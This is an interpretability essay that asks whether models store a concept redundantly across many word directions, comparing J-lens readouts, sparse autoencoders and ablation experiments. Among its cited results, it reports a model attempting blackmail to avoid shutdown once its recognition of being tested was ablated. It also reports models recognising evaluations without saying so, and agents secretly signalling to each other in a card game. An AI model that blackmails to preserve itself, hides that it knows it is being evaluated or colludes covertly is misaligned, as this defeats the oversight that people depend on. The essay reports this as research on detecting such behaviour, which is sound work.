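Sparse decomposition tries to avoid this by asking which few words could be added together to rebuild the activation. It looks for weights a_w that make

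‖h − Σ_w a_w v_w‖

as small as possible, with no negative weights and at most k weights above zero. The usual algorithm, gradient pursuit, picks the word direction that best matches whatever part of h is still unexplained, adjusts the weights, and repeats. In the example, it picks "begin" and stops, because nothing is left to explain.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, applied both methods to the same vectors. These were directions in Qwen3-32B, one for each of 31 languages, that separate the model's normal behaviour as an assistant from role-play. The first word in the decomposition was "recommendations" or "policies" for 26 of the languages. The ranked list had nouns related to assistance at the top and mostly Chinese literary terms at the bottom, which a decomposition without negative weights cannot include.

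The J-space is the set of all activations that such a decomposition can rebuild exactly. Gurnee and colleagues usually set k to at most 25, because beyond about 25, an extra word direction improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction did. Without this limit, the J-space would include every activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions and any activation could be rebuilt with enough words. The limit also means that the J-space isn't a subspace. If k were 1, it would be a set of rays, one for each word, and the sum of two points on different rays would usually lie on none of them.

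An activation's J-space component is the part of it closest to the J-space. In Sonnet 4.5, this component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

Even a sparse decomposition cannot show that a concept consists of separate words. Suppose the activation lies along the shared component c of a synonym cluster and contains nothing specific to any one word. Gradient pursuit picks one synonym first. If each pair of synonyms has a cosine of 0.4, the others still match the remainder at 60% of their original strength, so the algorithm keeps picking synonyms. It returns a list of them with positive weights, as it would if the model had activated each one separately.

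Interventions are more informative here. In one test, *Gathered, Not Admitted* copied an activation from one run of a model into another and removed the J-lens direction of the language that the activation represented. The 20 language directions overlap so much that removing one also removes most of the others. But the effect persisted when only the part of the direction perpendicular to the other 19 was removed, so it depended on the part specific to that language. Languages are category neighbours, and a model that confuses Spanish with French gives a wrong answer. Nothing similar forces the model to use the part of the "begin" direction that "start" doesn't share.

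### What one word brings with it

The evidence for concepts made of many words comes largely from an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 lists of 80 comma-separated words and took a ranked readout at each comma. They counted a word as present if it was among the top 25 tokens at any layer of the workspace.

After the model had read only "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it consisted mostly of animal words, including some that the model had not yet reached. When all 80 words in the list came from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readout within the first few items. When the words were unrelated, the readout at any comma contained only about six of those already read, or one or two at any single layer, and the total did not grow as the list went on.

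Words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them if the category stayed the same, but a change of category quickly removed most of them. When colours followed eight animals, a single colour made colour words dominant and removed most of the animals.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model is focusing on the category rather than recalling 80 separate items, and that it represents the category with the J-lens directions of its members. Similarly, they say that a count of 25 active directions need not mean 25 ideas, since several directions may together represent one broader concept.

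If the words for animals can jointly represent "animal", the words that mean "beginning" could jointly represent "beginning". But the experiment didn't test synonyms. "Whale" names a different animal from "shark", and "ocean" is only associated with "shark", so neither could replace "shark" without changing the meaning.

The ranked readout is also the method that overcounts, because an activation that pointed along one shared "animal" component would give all the animal words high scores. The 80 words were not all present at once, either. Each layer's top-25 list holds only 25 words, so a count near 80 must combine words from at least four layers.

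*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) repeated the test with four blocks of 20 words on three open models and found far fewer words. The count levelled off at 0.7 in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, and at 2.4 in Ouro and 1.8 in Huginn, two smaller models that pass the text through the same layers repeatedly. Sparse decomposition raised the counts to 2.0, 4.9 and 3.6, respectively. Wang and Reid attribute the low counts to how little the lens can extract, not to how much the models retain. Either way, these results don't yet independently support the idea that a whole category becomes active.

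Actual synonyms appear together in other readouts. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, Gurnee and colleagues found "fake", "false" and "fraud" in the readout, along with the Chinese character for "fake". In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) had copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash play a card game in which one player secretly signals to another. Just before the second player replied, its readout contained "decode" in several forms and languages. None of these appeared in the readout when the same player had honest instructions.

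Those readouts were ranked lists, but Wang and Reid also found translations using sparse decomposition. They asked Qwen which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. "Italy" was active at 344 combinations of layer and position, and the Chinese word for Italy at 102. We would expect this if the activation contained a separate amount of each translation, though a shared component could produce the same result.

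### Exchanging one word or several

To find out whether the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues often exchanged one word for another instead of deleting it. They placed the two directions in the columns of a matrix V and calculated the amount of each word in the activation, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which corrects for overlap. They then exchanged the two numbers to get c' and added the difference back:

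h' = h + V(c' − c)

This changes nothing outside the plane that the two directions span.

Exchanging a single pair of words in a model's internal state is often enough to change its answer. Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but answered 6 after "spider" was exchanged for "ant". On 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step of this kind, the exchange produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

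Swapping combinations of many word directions gave no clear advantage over swapping single ones. For 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations to get a vector for each intermediate concept, then decomposed each vector into 25 J-lens directions. Swapping these combinations changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping only the J-lens directions of the words for the two concepts did so in 60%. In a similar test, the model had to think of an item from a category and name it. Combinations of 16 directions brought the new item into the five most likely answers in 59% of trials, and single word directions did so in 88%. If a concept's effect were spread evenly over many word directions, we would expect the combinations to do better.

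In one example, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged several words that express the same concept. They asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the readout contained the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When they exchanged "big" for "long" and "bigger" for "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). The English words were therefore part of how the model reached a Chinese answer.

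The experiment exchanged "big" and "bigger" together, so it doesn't show whether exchanging "big" alone would have changed the answer. The remaining "bigger" might have been enough to keep the answer at 大, or it might have made no difference. A comparison of lenses in the paper's appendix, which seems to use the same prompt, also lists "large" among the words in the middle layers. The answer changed even though the exchange did not target "large".

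In Molinari and Bettineschi's card game, a secret signal told the second player whether the count was negative, neutral or "hot". They exchanged "HOT" with "Negative", one of the two most frequent forms of that word in the readouts, and left the other form in place. The player then read 30% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. When they made the exchange 25% stronger, this rose to 57%. Exchanging random pairs of words had no such effect. The other form may have supported the correct reading in the remaining hands, but so may many other things, and they would have had to exchange both forms to find out.

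An exchange is also an easier test to pass than an ablation, because it adds a competing word as well as removing one. "Ant" may outweigh "spider" even if a few other words for spiders are still active. An ablation adds no competing word, so the remaining synonyms are more likely to determine the answer.

### Removing a whole list

The largest effects in Gurnee and colleagues' paper come from ablating long lists of words. In one experiment's scenario, an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the scenario as a test and never attempted blackmail.

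The researchers collected 28 tokens that unambiguously showed this recognition and were among the top 20 in the readout at some layer and position. By the definition used here, the list is a synonym cluster, with near-synonyms such as "fake", "sham", "mock" and "dummy", plus some looser associates such as "scenario" and "benchmark". Of the 28 tokens, 21 share a stem with another on the list, as "simulation", "simul", "simulate" and "simulator" do.

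With these directions removed at all positions in the workspace layers, the model stated that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (six versions of the scenario, run 30 times each), up from none in 180. In most of the other runs it still refused, now on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

The model therefore did not usually use a synonym for the ablated words, although "test" was available. The list contains "testing" but not "test", and without the ablation the model's reasoning typically began by calling the situation "clearly a test of my ethics". If word directions were entirely separate, the ablation would have left "test" at full strength. With an average cosine of 0.4 between directions and equal scores, jointly ablating 28 words would have left "test" with about 5% of its score. The result therefore fits overlapping directions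 better than separate ones, unless "test" had little activity to begin with.

The size of the effect may also depend on how the researchers subtracted the directions. They do not specify in the main text whether they removed the joint subspace or subtracted each projection separately. Because the 28 directions overlap, subtracting them separately would have reversed the concept.

The 3% also measures only what the model stated, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but brought the subject up less often (2.3% against 11.0%). Donnelly and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever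 it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They built 22 J-lens readouts from groups of words about evaluation and deployment, and none reliably predicted the symbol. A list of words may therefore miss some of the recognition. In the blackmail scenario, however, the change in behaviour suggests that the ablation removed more than the model's ability to mention the test.

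Two further lists come from a training experiment. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that applied to the situation. The model was more honest in later tests, even though they never asked it to reflect in them. Words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" had also become more active in its workspace.

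On one benchmark, the model had to report on work in which an agent had made up a software bug. On the other, its instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user. For each benchmark, the researchers selected, from the words whose activity had increased most, those related to ethics and reflection, and ablated them in both the original and the trained model. The scores below run from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest).

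| Benchmark | Tokens ablated | Original model | Original, ablated | Trained model | Trained, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up bug | 176 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden order | 63 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The first row is strong evidence because the original model serves as a control. Ablating 176 directions did not make the original model any less honest, so the edit wasn't simply damaging the model. The ablation reduced the difference between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, removing most of the training's effect.

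In the second row, the difference between the two models fell only from 0.33 to 0.25. The trained model's score rose (worsened) by 0.18, about half of the training gain of 0.33, but the original model's score also rose by 0.10. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the training gain comes from words outside their list or from changes that the lens does not detect.

The lists of 176 and 63 words belong to different benchmarks, so comparing their results does not show whether ablating more words has a larger effect. Measuring how the effect grows with the number of words would require ablating 1, 10, 60 and 170 words on the same benchmark.

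### Removing whatever is most active

In a broader ablation, Gurnee and colleagues chose words by activity instead of meaning. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words among the ten most likely next tokens. They made this exception so that the ablation would disturb the model's reasoning and not simply block its next word.

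The model still wrote fluently, and its predictions changed little at most positions in ordinary text. Where they did change, the model had usually lost something it had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name, and it predicted something plausible but generic instead. The ablated words at these positions were often related to the lost inference.

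The same pattern held across 14 tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a given passage. It dropped sharply on translation, analogies, summaries and questions with several steps, and in the strongest version accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance on arithmetic word problems dropped much less when the model could write out its working.

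This ablation result counts as a generic continuation, not a substitution. If one active word for a topic could replace another, removing ten at once would probably remove the replacements too, so we would expect generic guesses. But the ten words can belong to several concepts, and the experiment doesn't show how many of them had to be removed to produce the generic guesses. Because it makes an exception for likely next tokens, the experiment is also a poor test of whether "start" replaces "begin" in the output.

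### One direction against ten

A concept is redundant if the model still works after any one word on the list is removed but fails when the whole list is removed. Removing all 28 words at once can't show this, because the model would also fail if it depended on just one of them.

In an appendix that compares the J-lens with older methods, Gurnee and colleagues removed the direction for a single word, the intermediate concept (such as "spider"), and measured how much the model's output changed. On questions with several steps, removing the direction found by the J-lens changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction found by either of two other lenses. This is good evidence that the J-lens finds directions that the model uses.

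The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the probability of token i before the ablation and q_i its probability afterwards. KL divergence gives the size of a change but not what replaced what. Suppose a model gives "begin" a probability of 0.50 and "start" and "cancel" 0.25 each. One ablation exchanges the probabilities of "begin" and "start", and another those of "begin" and "cancel". Both have a KL divergence of 0.17, although the first preserves the meaning and the second reverses it.

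Wang and Reid come closest to making the missing comparison. For questions that a model answered correctly, they removed either the J-lens direction of the concept in the question or the subspace spanned by the ten directions that best reconstructed the activation at each layer and position. The table shows the share of answers that remained correct.

| Model and place of ablation | One concept direction | Ten directions |
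|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers | 72% | 64% |
| Huginn, last part of the loop | 61% (17 of 28) | 0% (0 of 28) |
| Ouro, second of four loops | 100% (42 of 42) | 14% (6 of 42) |

In the control experiments, removing the direction of one unrelated word never changed an answer, and removing ten random directions left 87% to 97% of answers correct.

Ouro is the clearest case of a model that still works after losing one direction but not after losing ten. Wang and Reid explain this by its later loops, which restore a single missing direction but not a larger part of the state. Qwen is an ordinary transformer without such loops, and the difference there was much smaller. Removing one direction caused a drop of 28 percentage points, and removing ten caused a drop of 36. If each question's concept had been spread over many interchangeable words, removing one direction should have had almost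 no effect.

However, Qwen still gave the correct answer 53% of the time after Wang and Reid removed the answer's own J-lens direction from the middle layers. Ouro did so 19% of the time, and Huginn never did. These correct answers did not depend on a synonym, because the model produced the same word without its direction in those layers.

The ten directions in this experiment are not a set of synonyms and can include words for other parts of the question, so the extra errors may come from losing those parts rather than more words for the same concept. The score also counts only correct answers, so a wrong answer could be another member of the same category, a generic guess or nonsense. A direct test would remove the "begin" direction while the model processes a set of prompts, then remove the directions for "begin" and nine of its synonyms on the same prompts, and record which words the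 model used each time.

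## Whether the many directions belong to the model or to the tool

Even that test would leave an objection to the second explanation. The J-lens has one vector for every token in the vocabulary, so it gives "begin", "start" and "commence" three directions whether or not the model represents them separately. Some of the separation between synonyms therefore comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and the open question is how much of it also exists in the model.

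The vocabulary can also split a concept that the model represents as one. Many models write 22 as two tokens, one for each digit, so the J-lens has no vector for twenty-two and can show it only through "2" and related words. Qwen's vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. When Qwen3.6-27B reads a pun or an ambiguous line of poetry, its readout often contains three different tokens that all mean roughly "what does this mean", plus one for "this sentence". With a purely English vocabulary, the same state would probably show up as scattered words, or not at all.

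### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't start from the vocabulary, so it looks like an independent check. It rewrites each activation in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation and f lists how active each feature is. The function σ sets negative values to zero, so most features are inactive at any moment. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the sum of these directions, weighted by f, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise

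L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes the SAE to use few features at a time, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some variants drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features. The researcher chooses the width, the total number of features.

### Why one feature becomes several

An SAE's width, the number of features it has, affects which features a researcher finds. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on a one-layer transformer. The SAE with 512 features had one that was active on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They called this effect "feature splitting".

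A small calculation shows how splitting could affect synonyms. Suppose the activation is v₁ in a "begin" context and v₂ in a "start" context, and the cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 0.4. As before, each direction is the sum of the shared component c and a part unique to that direction. The table compares three dictionaries for these activations, with λ = 0.1.

| Dictionary | Features active at once | Total activity | Squared error | Loss |
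|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature, along the average of v₁ and v₂ | 1 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Two features, one for each word | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Three features: c and each word's own part | 2 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.14 |

An SAE with only one feature available for the concept will use the average. With two, it can remove the error by splitting that feature. The third dictionary describes how the vectors were built, but its loss is higher because it needs two active features where the second dictionary needs one. This is true for any cosine between 0 and 1. An SAE can therefore return two separate word features when the model has one shared component, and a researcher who reads the list will not see what the words have in common.

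Bricken and colleagues conjectured instead that splitting occurs because the model has a large set of "true features", similar ones lie close together, and a small dictionary merges them. Their base64 example supports this to some extent. One of the three features was active mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit feature lowered the predicted probability of another digit, correctly, because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. This split followed a distinction that affects the model's predictions. But in a January 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they still had no clear evidence of having found the true features.

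There is also evidence that splitting can go too far. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied a task in which the model must identify the indirect object of a sentence, and found that features with only two possible values split into many smaller ones with no clear interpretation.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their transformer, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a new SAE on its activations. The SAE still found many features for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature", but the researchers could make little sense of its other features. Separate features for "begin" and "start" may therefore reflect only that they are different tokens in the input. Features that respond to the concept across several words would be better evidence of something the model has learned.

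### When a specific feature takes over from a general one

Feature splitting produces several narrow features, while feature absorption produces a general feature that fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a model represents the concept of beginning as one direction c, and the word "commence" adds its own perpendicular component u. The activation is then c in a "begin" or "start" context and c + u in a "commence" context.

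The obvious dictionary has a general feature along c and a specific one along u. In a "commence" context, both have activity 1, for a total of 2. If the specific feature points along c + u instead, it can have activity √2, or about 1.41, while the general feature is off. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty is lower. To be off in that context, the general feature only has to measure x·c − x·u, which is 1 for "begin" and 0 for "commence".

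Suppose an experimenter now sets the general feature to zero. "Begin" and "start" lose the concept, but "commence" keeps all of it, because the general feature was already off for that word. The model has only one direction for the concept, c, but this result makes it look as if there were a second copy. Projecting c out of the activation would have removed the concept in all three contexts. Setting a feature to zero and removing its direction are therefore different ablations, and an experimenter who suspects absorption should try both.

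Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and found it in both artificial data and real models. In the artificial data, each activation was a sum of up to four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when a specific feature occurred only together with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one, as in the example.

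Chanin and colleagues used spelling to study real models. In Gemma 2 2B, one SAE feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". A feature for variants of the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for the letter S, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating what was left had no significant effect, so the "short" feature had been carrying the information about the letter.

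To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main features for the letter. They counted a word as absorbed if one other feature had a much larger ablation effect than the rest and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher, because their measure misses cases in which several features absorb the letter together.

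Their test cannot be used in late layers, where attention has already moved the information to another position. Instead of ablating each feature, *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, therefore measures how much the feature contributes along the probe's direction. It first adds any split features to the main ones, so that a letter with separate features for "L" and "l" doesn't count as absorbed.

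A gap in a general feature can have causes other than absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also found that absorption grows with width and sparsity. But in one type of SAE with fewer than about 50 active features, the main features for a letter covered only 9% to 70% of its words, and no other feature had absorbed the rest. These SAEs had no feature for the letter.

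First letters are convenient for testing absorption because every word has a known answer, but synonyms share meaning rather than spelling. The same logic should apply to meaning whenever one concept implies another. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of India, which implies Asia, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extended the absorption test to families of concepts. "Commence" similarly implies beginning. A rare synonym with its own feature is therefore a likely place for absorption, and an experimenter might take such a word for a spare copy.

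### Whether SAE features are basic units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that there is probably no width at which an SAE finds the model's own units. If there were, researchers could use that width and count the units. Their first method, stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature contains information that the smaller SAE had missed, and if it gets worse, the feature duplicates what was already there.

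"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes an experiment with eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Features from a larger SAE were added to a smaller one, and the cosine between feature directions predicted the effect fairly well. Features with a cosine below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, and closer ones tended to make it worse. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, so a synonym's absence from one is weak evidence that the model lacks a direction for it.

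Other features in the larger SAEs were close to several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. An SAE with room for nine features can learn one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so training favours it even though the nine features contain no new information.

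For their second method, they trained another SAE on the feature directions of the first. This meta-SAE rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 features, using about four for each. It rebuilt the direction for "Einstein" as a sum of parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. To check that the parts made sense, they gave a language model descriptions of one feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

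The same method could test whether "begin" and "start" are separate. If their features broke down into one shared part for beginning and a small part for each word, the SAE would have created much of the apparent separation. The test probably wouldn't settle the question, because the meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The other 45% could contain differences the model uses to distinguish synonyms, or noise from training.

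### How well suppressing features removes a concept

An SAE that splits and absorbs features could still be useful for removing a concept if the researcher found all the relevant features. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing concepts in Gemma 2 2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. The concepts were classes in five labelled datasets, such as sports in a set of news articles or nouns in a set of tagged words.

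One method, full masking, sets the features most active on the concept to zero. Another, which they introduced and named APP, multiplies each feature's activity by 1 − p, where p is the probability that this level of activity came from the target concept. At p = 0.75, a quarter of the activity remains. They applied both methods to SAE features and to the model's own neurons, and measured how much more accuracy fell on the target class than on the others. The table shows their results for news articles in Gemma. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so a smaller rise is better.

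| Method | Extra fall in accuracy on the target | Extra fall in confidence | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| APP, model's neurons | 0.347 | 0.266 | 0.394 |
| APP, SAE with 65,000 features | 0.601 | 0.442 | 0.230 |
| Full masking, model's neurons | 0.096 | 0.080 | 16.914 |
| Full masking, SAE with 65,000 features | 0.602 | 0.006 | 4.763 |

For Gemma, the researchers compared four SAEs with the model's neurons on all five datasets, by both accuracy and confidence. APP was more selective on SAE features than on neurons in 38 of these 40 comparisons, but full masking was more selective in only 19. Removal was also more selective with SAE features in the DeepSeek model. The SAE features therefore separated the concepts better than the neurons did, but the gain depended on how the researchers suppressed the features.

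These scores measure selectivity, not whether the concept is gone. The score is 0.6 if accuracy on sports falls from 90% to 30% and the other classes are unaffected, but also if sports falls to 10% and the others lose 20 points each. For parts of speech, full masking of the same SAE's features scored exactly 0, which could mean it changed nothing or damaged every class equally. Fereidouni and colleagues also worked with broad classes, so their results don't show what a model does with "start" after losing "begin". Full masking would probably miss a feature that is active only on "commence", because a rare word contributes little to a feature's average activity.

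*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAE features controlled the model less well than features derived from labelled examples on a grammatical task. So if suppressing a set of SAE features leaves part of a concept behind, the model may have a second copy of the concept, or the features may have captured its only copy poorly.

### What critics of the J-lens found

The J-lens has no width to choose, but its readouts have other problems. One attempt to reproduce its advantage over the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to every layer, failed on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The J-lens ranked it lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining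 layer, the J-lens did better by a single rank, 220 against 221, which is too small a difference to mean anything. It also did worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which it should be better at.

A variant of that experiment shows how a ranking can mislead. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens matrix, the J-lens scored better than the other lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top token was always one of nine fillers, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens that always ranks them highly scores well without reading anything from the activation. The replication also found a correlation of 0.66 between how common a token was and a constant that both lenses add to its score. Subtracting the constant changed the ranks a lot, but the J-lens still scored worse.

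Synonyms differ in frequency, so this warning applies to them too. "Start" is far more common than "commence", and may rank higher for that reason alone. The length of a word's vector also affects its rank. If two words' vectors have the same positive cosine with an activation but one is 20% longer, its score is 20% higher, and it may be the only one to reach the top 25. A researcher who builds a synonym cluster from ranked readouts may therefore miss the rare members, and the ablation will then leave them in place.

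The failure on GPT-2 probably doesn't extend to all models. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves little for the J-lens to correct. Too little data is a less likely explanation. The replication used 30 texts and then 150, while Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000, but Gurnee and colleagues' tests suggest that ten are almost enough. A separate group reproduced several of their experiments with 25 texts on Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 75 times the size of GPT-2 medium, although the bands of layers were less distinct. Wang and Reid intervened on the same model, and Molinari and Bettineschi on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both pairs changed the models' answers where random controls did not. The J-lens evidently finds something that larger models use, though not necessarily the exact directions they use.

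A reviewer of Gurnee and colleagues' paper expects J-lens directions to be noisy approximations, so that ablating one removes only a fraction of the concept. Suppose a model represents the concept of beginning with a single direction c, and the J-lens direction v has a cosine of 0.8 with it. If the activation is c, ablating v leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the concept, or 64% if the cosine is 0.6. The model may then write "start" even though it has no second copy of the concept and no separate direction for "start".

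One can compensate by subtracting more than the ordinary ablation formula does. With a cosine of 0.8, multiplying the subtraction by 1.56 removes the rest of c. But it also increases the unwanted change perpendicular to c from 0.48 to 0.75 of the activation's original length, which may disturb something else.

Experiments on Qwen fit this account. Ablating the tokens for "what does this mean" generally had no effect, but a stronger subtraction made the model miss puns it had previously caught. When told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, for example, it listed the health benefits of eggs. Either noise in the direction or the remaining representations of the same concept could explain why the plain ablation failed, so a failed ablation of one word is poor evidence of redundancy.

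In another experiment, "gcd" (greatest common divisor) appeared in Qwen's readout when the model had to find the least common multiple of two numbers, but the J-lens direction for "gcd" had no causal effect. The researchers then averaged activations over problems with the same divisor and used these averages to change the divisor from 9 to 3. For 27 and 90, the model's answer changed from 270 to 810, as it should if the model divides the product by the divisor. The model did use the divisor, as the readout suggested, but represented it along a different direction from the word's.

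The reviewer also questioned the ablation of 28 words in the blackmail scenario. Banning those words from the output might also have made the model mention a test much less often, and each word a model writes affects what it writes next. However, 29% of the original runs (about 52 of 180) never stated that the scenario was a test, and none of those led to blackmail either. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail at the rate seen after the ablation, about 7%, the chance of no cases in 52 runs would be roughly 2%. Those runs may differ from the rest in other ways, so a control that only bans the words from the output would be more convincing.

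### Evidence that the tool could not create

A first check is to train several SAEs with different widths and random starting values. If the number of features for the concept of beginning keeps growing with the width, that number reflects the SAE rather than the model. The features could still span the same subspace each time, which would need a separate check. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses a measure of duplication that would help here, the average of each feature's highest cosine with any other feature. SAEs trained on the same text may also agree because of patterns in the text, so the comparison needs a model with shuffled weights as a control.

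Agreement between different methods is harder to attribute to the tool. The J-lens depends on the vocabulary and an SAE depends on the sparsity penalty, but averaging activations over "begin" contexts and "start" contexts depends on neither. Gurnee and colleagues compared directions found from average activations with those found with the J-lens on multi-step arithmetic, and both had their effects in the same bands of layers. For a synonym cluster, the methods would also have to agree on the part of each word's direction that the other words don't share.

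Interventions provide the strongest evidence. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what later layers do with them, so if a feature has a sensible effect on the output, that effect must come from the model. This argument is weaker for the J-lens, which is calculated from average effects on later layers, though an average over many texts does not determine what happens on a new task.

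The most informative intervention would remove only the part of "begin" that is perpendicular to "start", in a task that depends on the concept but requires neither word in the answer. If performance doesn't change, the model probably uses that part only to choose between words. If performance falls, and falls further when the part specific to "start" is also removed, the model is using both parts.

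## Meaning is carried separately from wording

If a model uses the part specific to "begin" only to choose between words, removing that part can leave the meaning intact. The third explanation extends this idea from directions to components, with some components carrying a word's meaning and others its exact tokens. When an edit removes the wording, the meaning is still available, and the model produces another word for it. The second explanation requires "start" to be active before the ablation, whereas under the third the model can select it afterwards.

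### How a model copies text

Each attention block in a transformer consists of attention heads that work in parallel. At position t, a head gives every position s up to t a weight A_ts, and the weights add up to one. Researchers say that the head attends to the positions with large weights. It then adds this vector to the residual stream:

Σ_s A_ts O V x_s

Here x_s is the state at position s. In Llama-2-7b, the matrix V compresses this state from 4,096 numbers to 128, and O expands the result back to 4,096. The product OV determines what each position contributes to the head's output, scaled by that position's attention weight.

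Some heads perform induction, which means copying from earlier in the same text. Suppose a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model reads the word, an early head records at "ax" that the previous token was "w". If another "w" appears later, an induction head matches it with this record, attends to "ax" and raises the probability of "ax" as the next token. Because the match doesn't depend on meaning, induction works even for nonsense, but it can't explain how a model translates a word, since the word and its translation usually have different tokens.

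In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that models also have heads that copy whole words by meaning. They compared this to a theory of human reading in which one route goes from letters to sounds and another goes directly to meaning. In deep dyslexia, the disorder that Hinton and Shallice modelled, the route from letters to sounds is damaged, but patients can still roughly reach a word's meaning.

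To find such heads, the team measured the effect of each one:

1. Write a line of random tokens followed by a name of several tokens, such as "waxwing". On the next line, repeat the random tokens and the first token of the name. Record the head's output at the last random token, just before the repeated "w".
2. Write a second prompt in which the first line consists of different random tokens, so that there is nothing to copy.
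3. Insert the recorded output at the same position in the second prompt, and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises one position later.

A head that copied only the next token would help predict "w" but not "ax", so a rise for "ax" suggests the head copied the whole name. The average rise over 1,024 names is the head's concept copying score. For token-level heads, the team replaced the names with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

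Single heads had tiny effects. The highest concept copying score in Llama-2-7b was 0.0011, about a tenth of a percentage point, and the second highest was about ten times lower. The scores are therefore better for ranking heads than for showing what any one of them does. However, no head raised the probability of a random token two places ahead by more than a third of the largest increase for names, so the concept-level heads don't simply copy lists of tokens.

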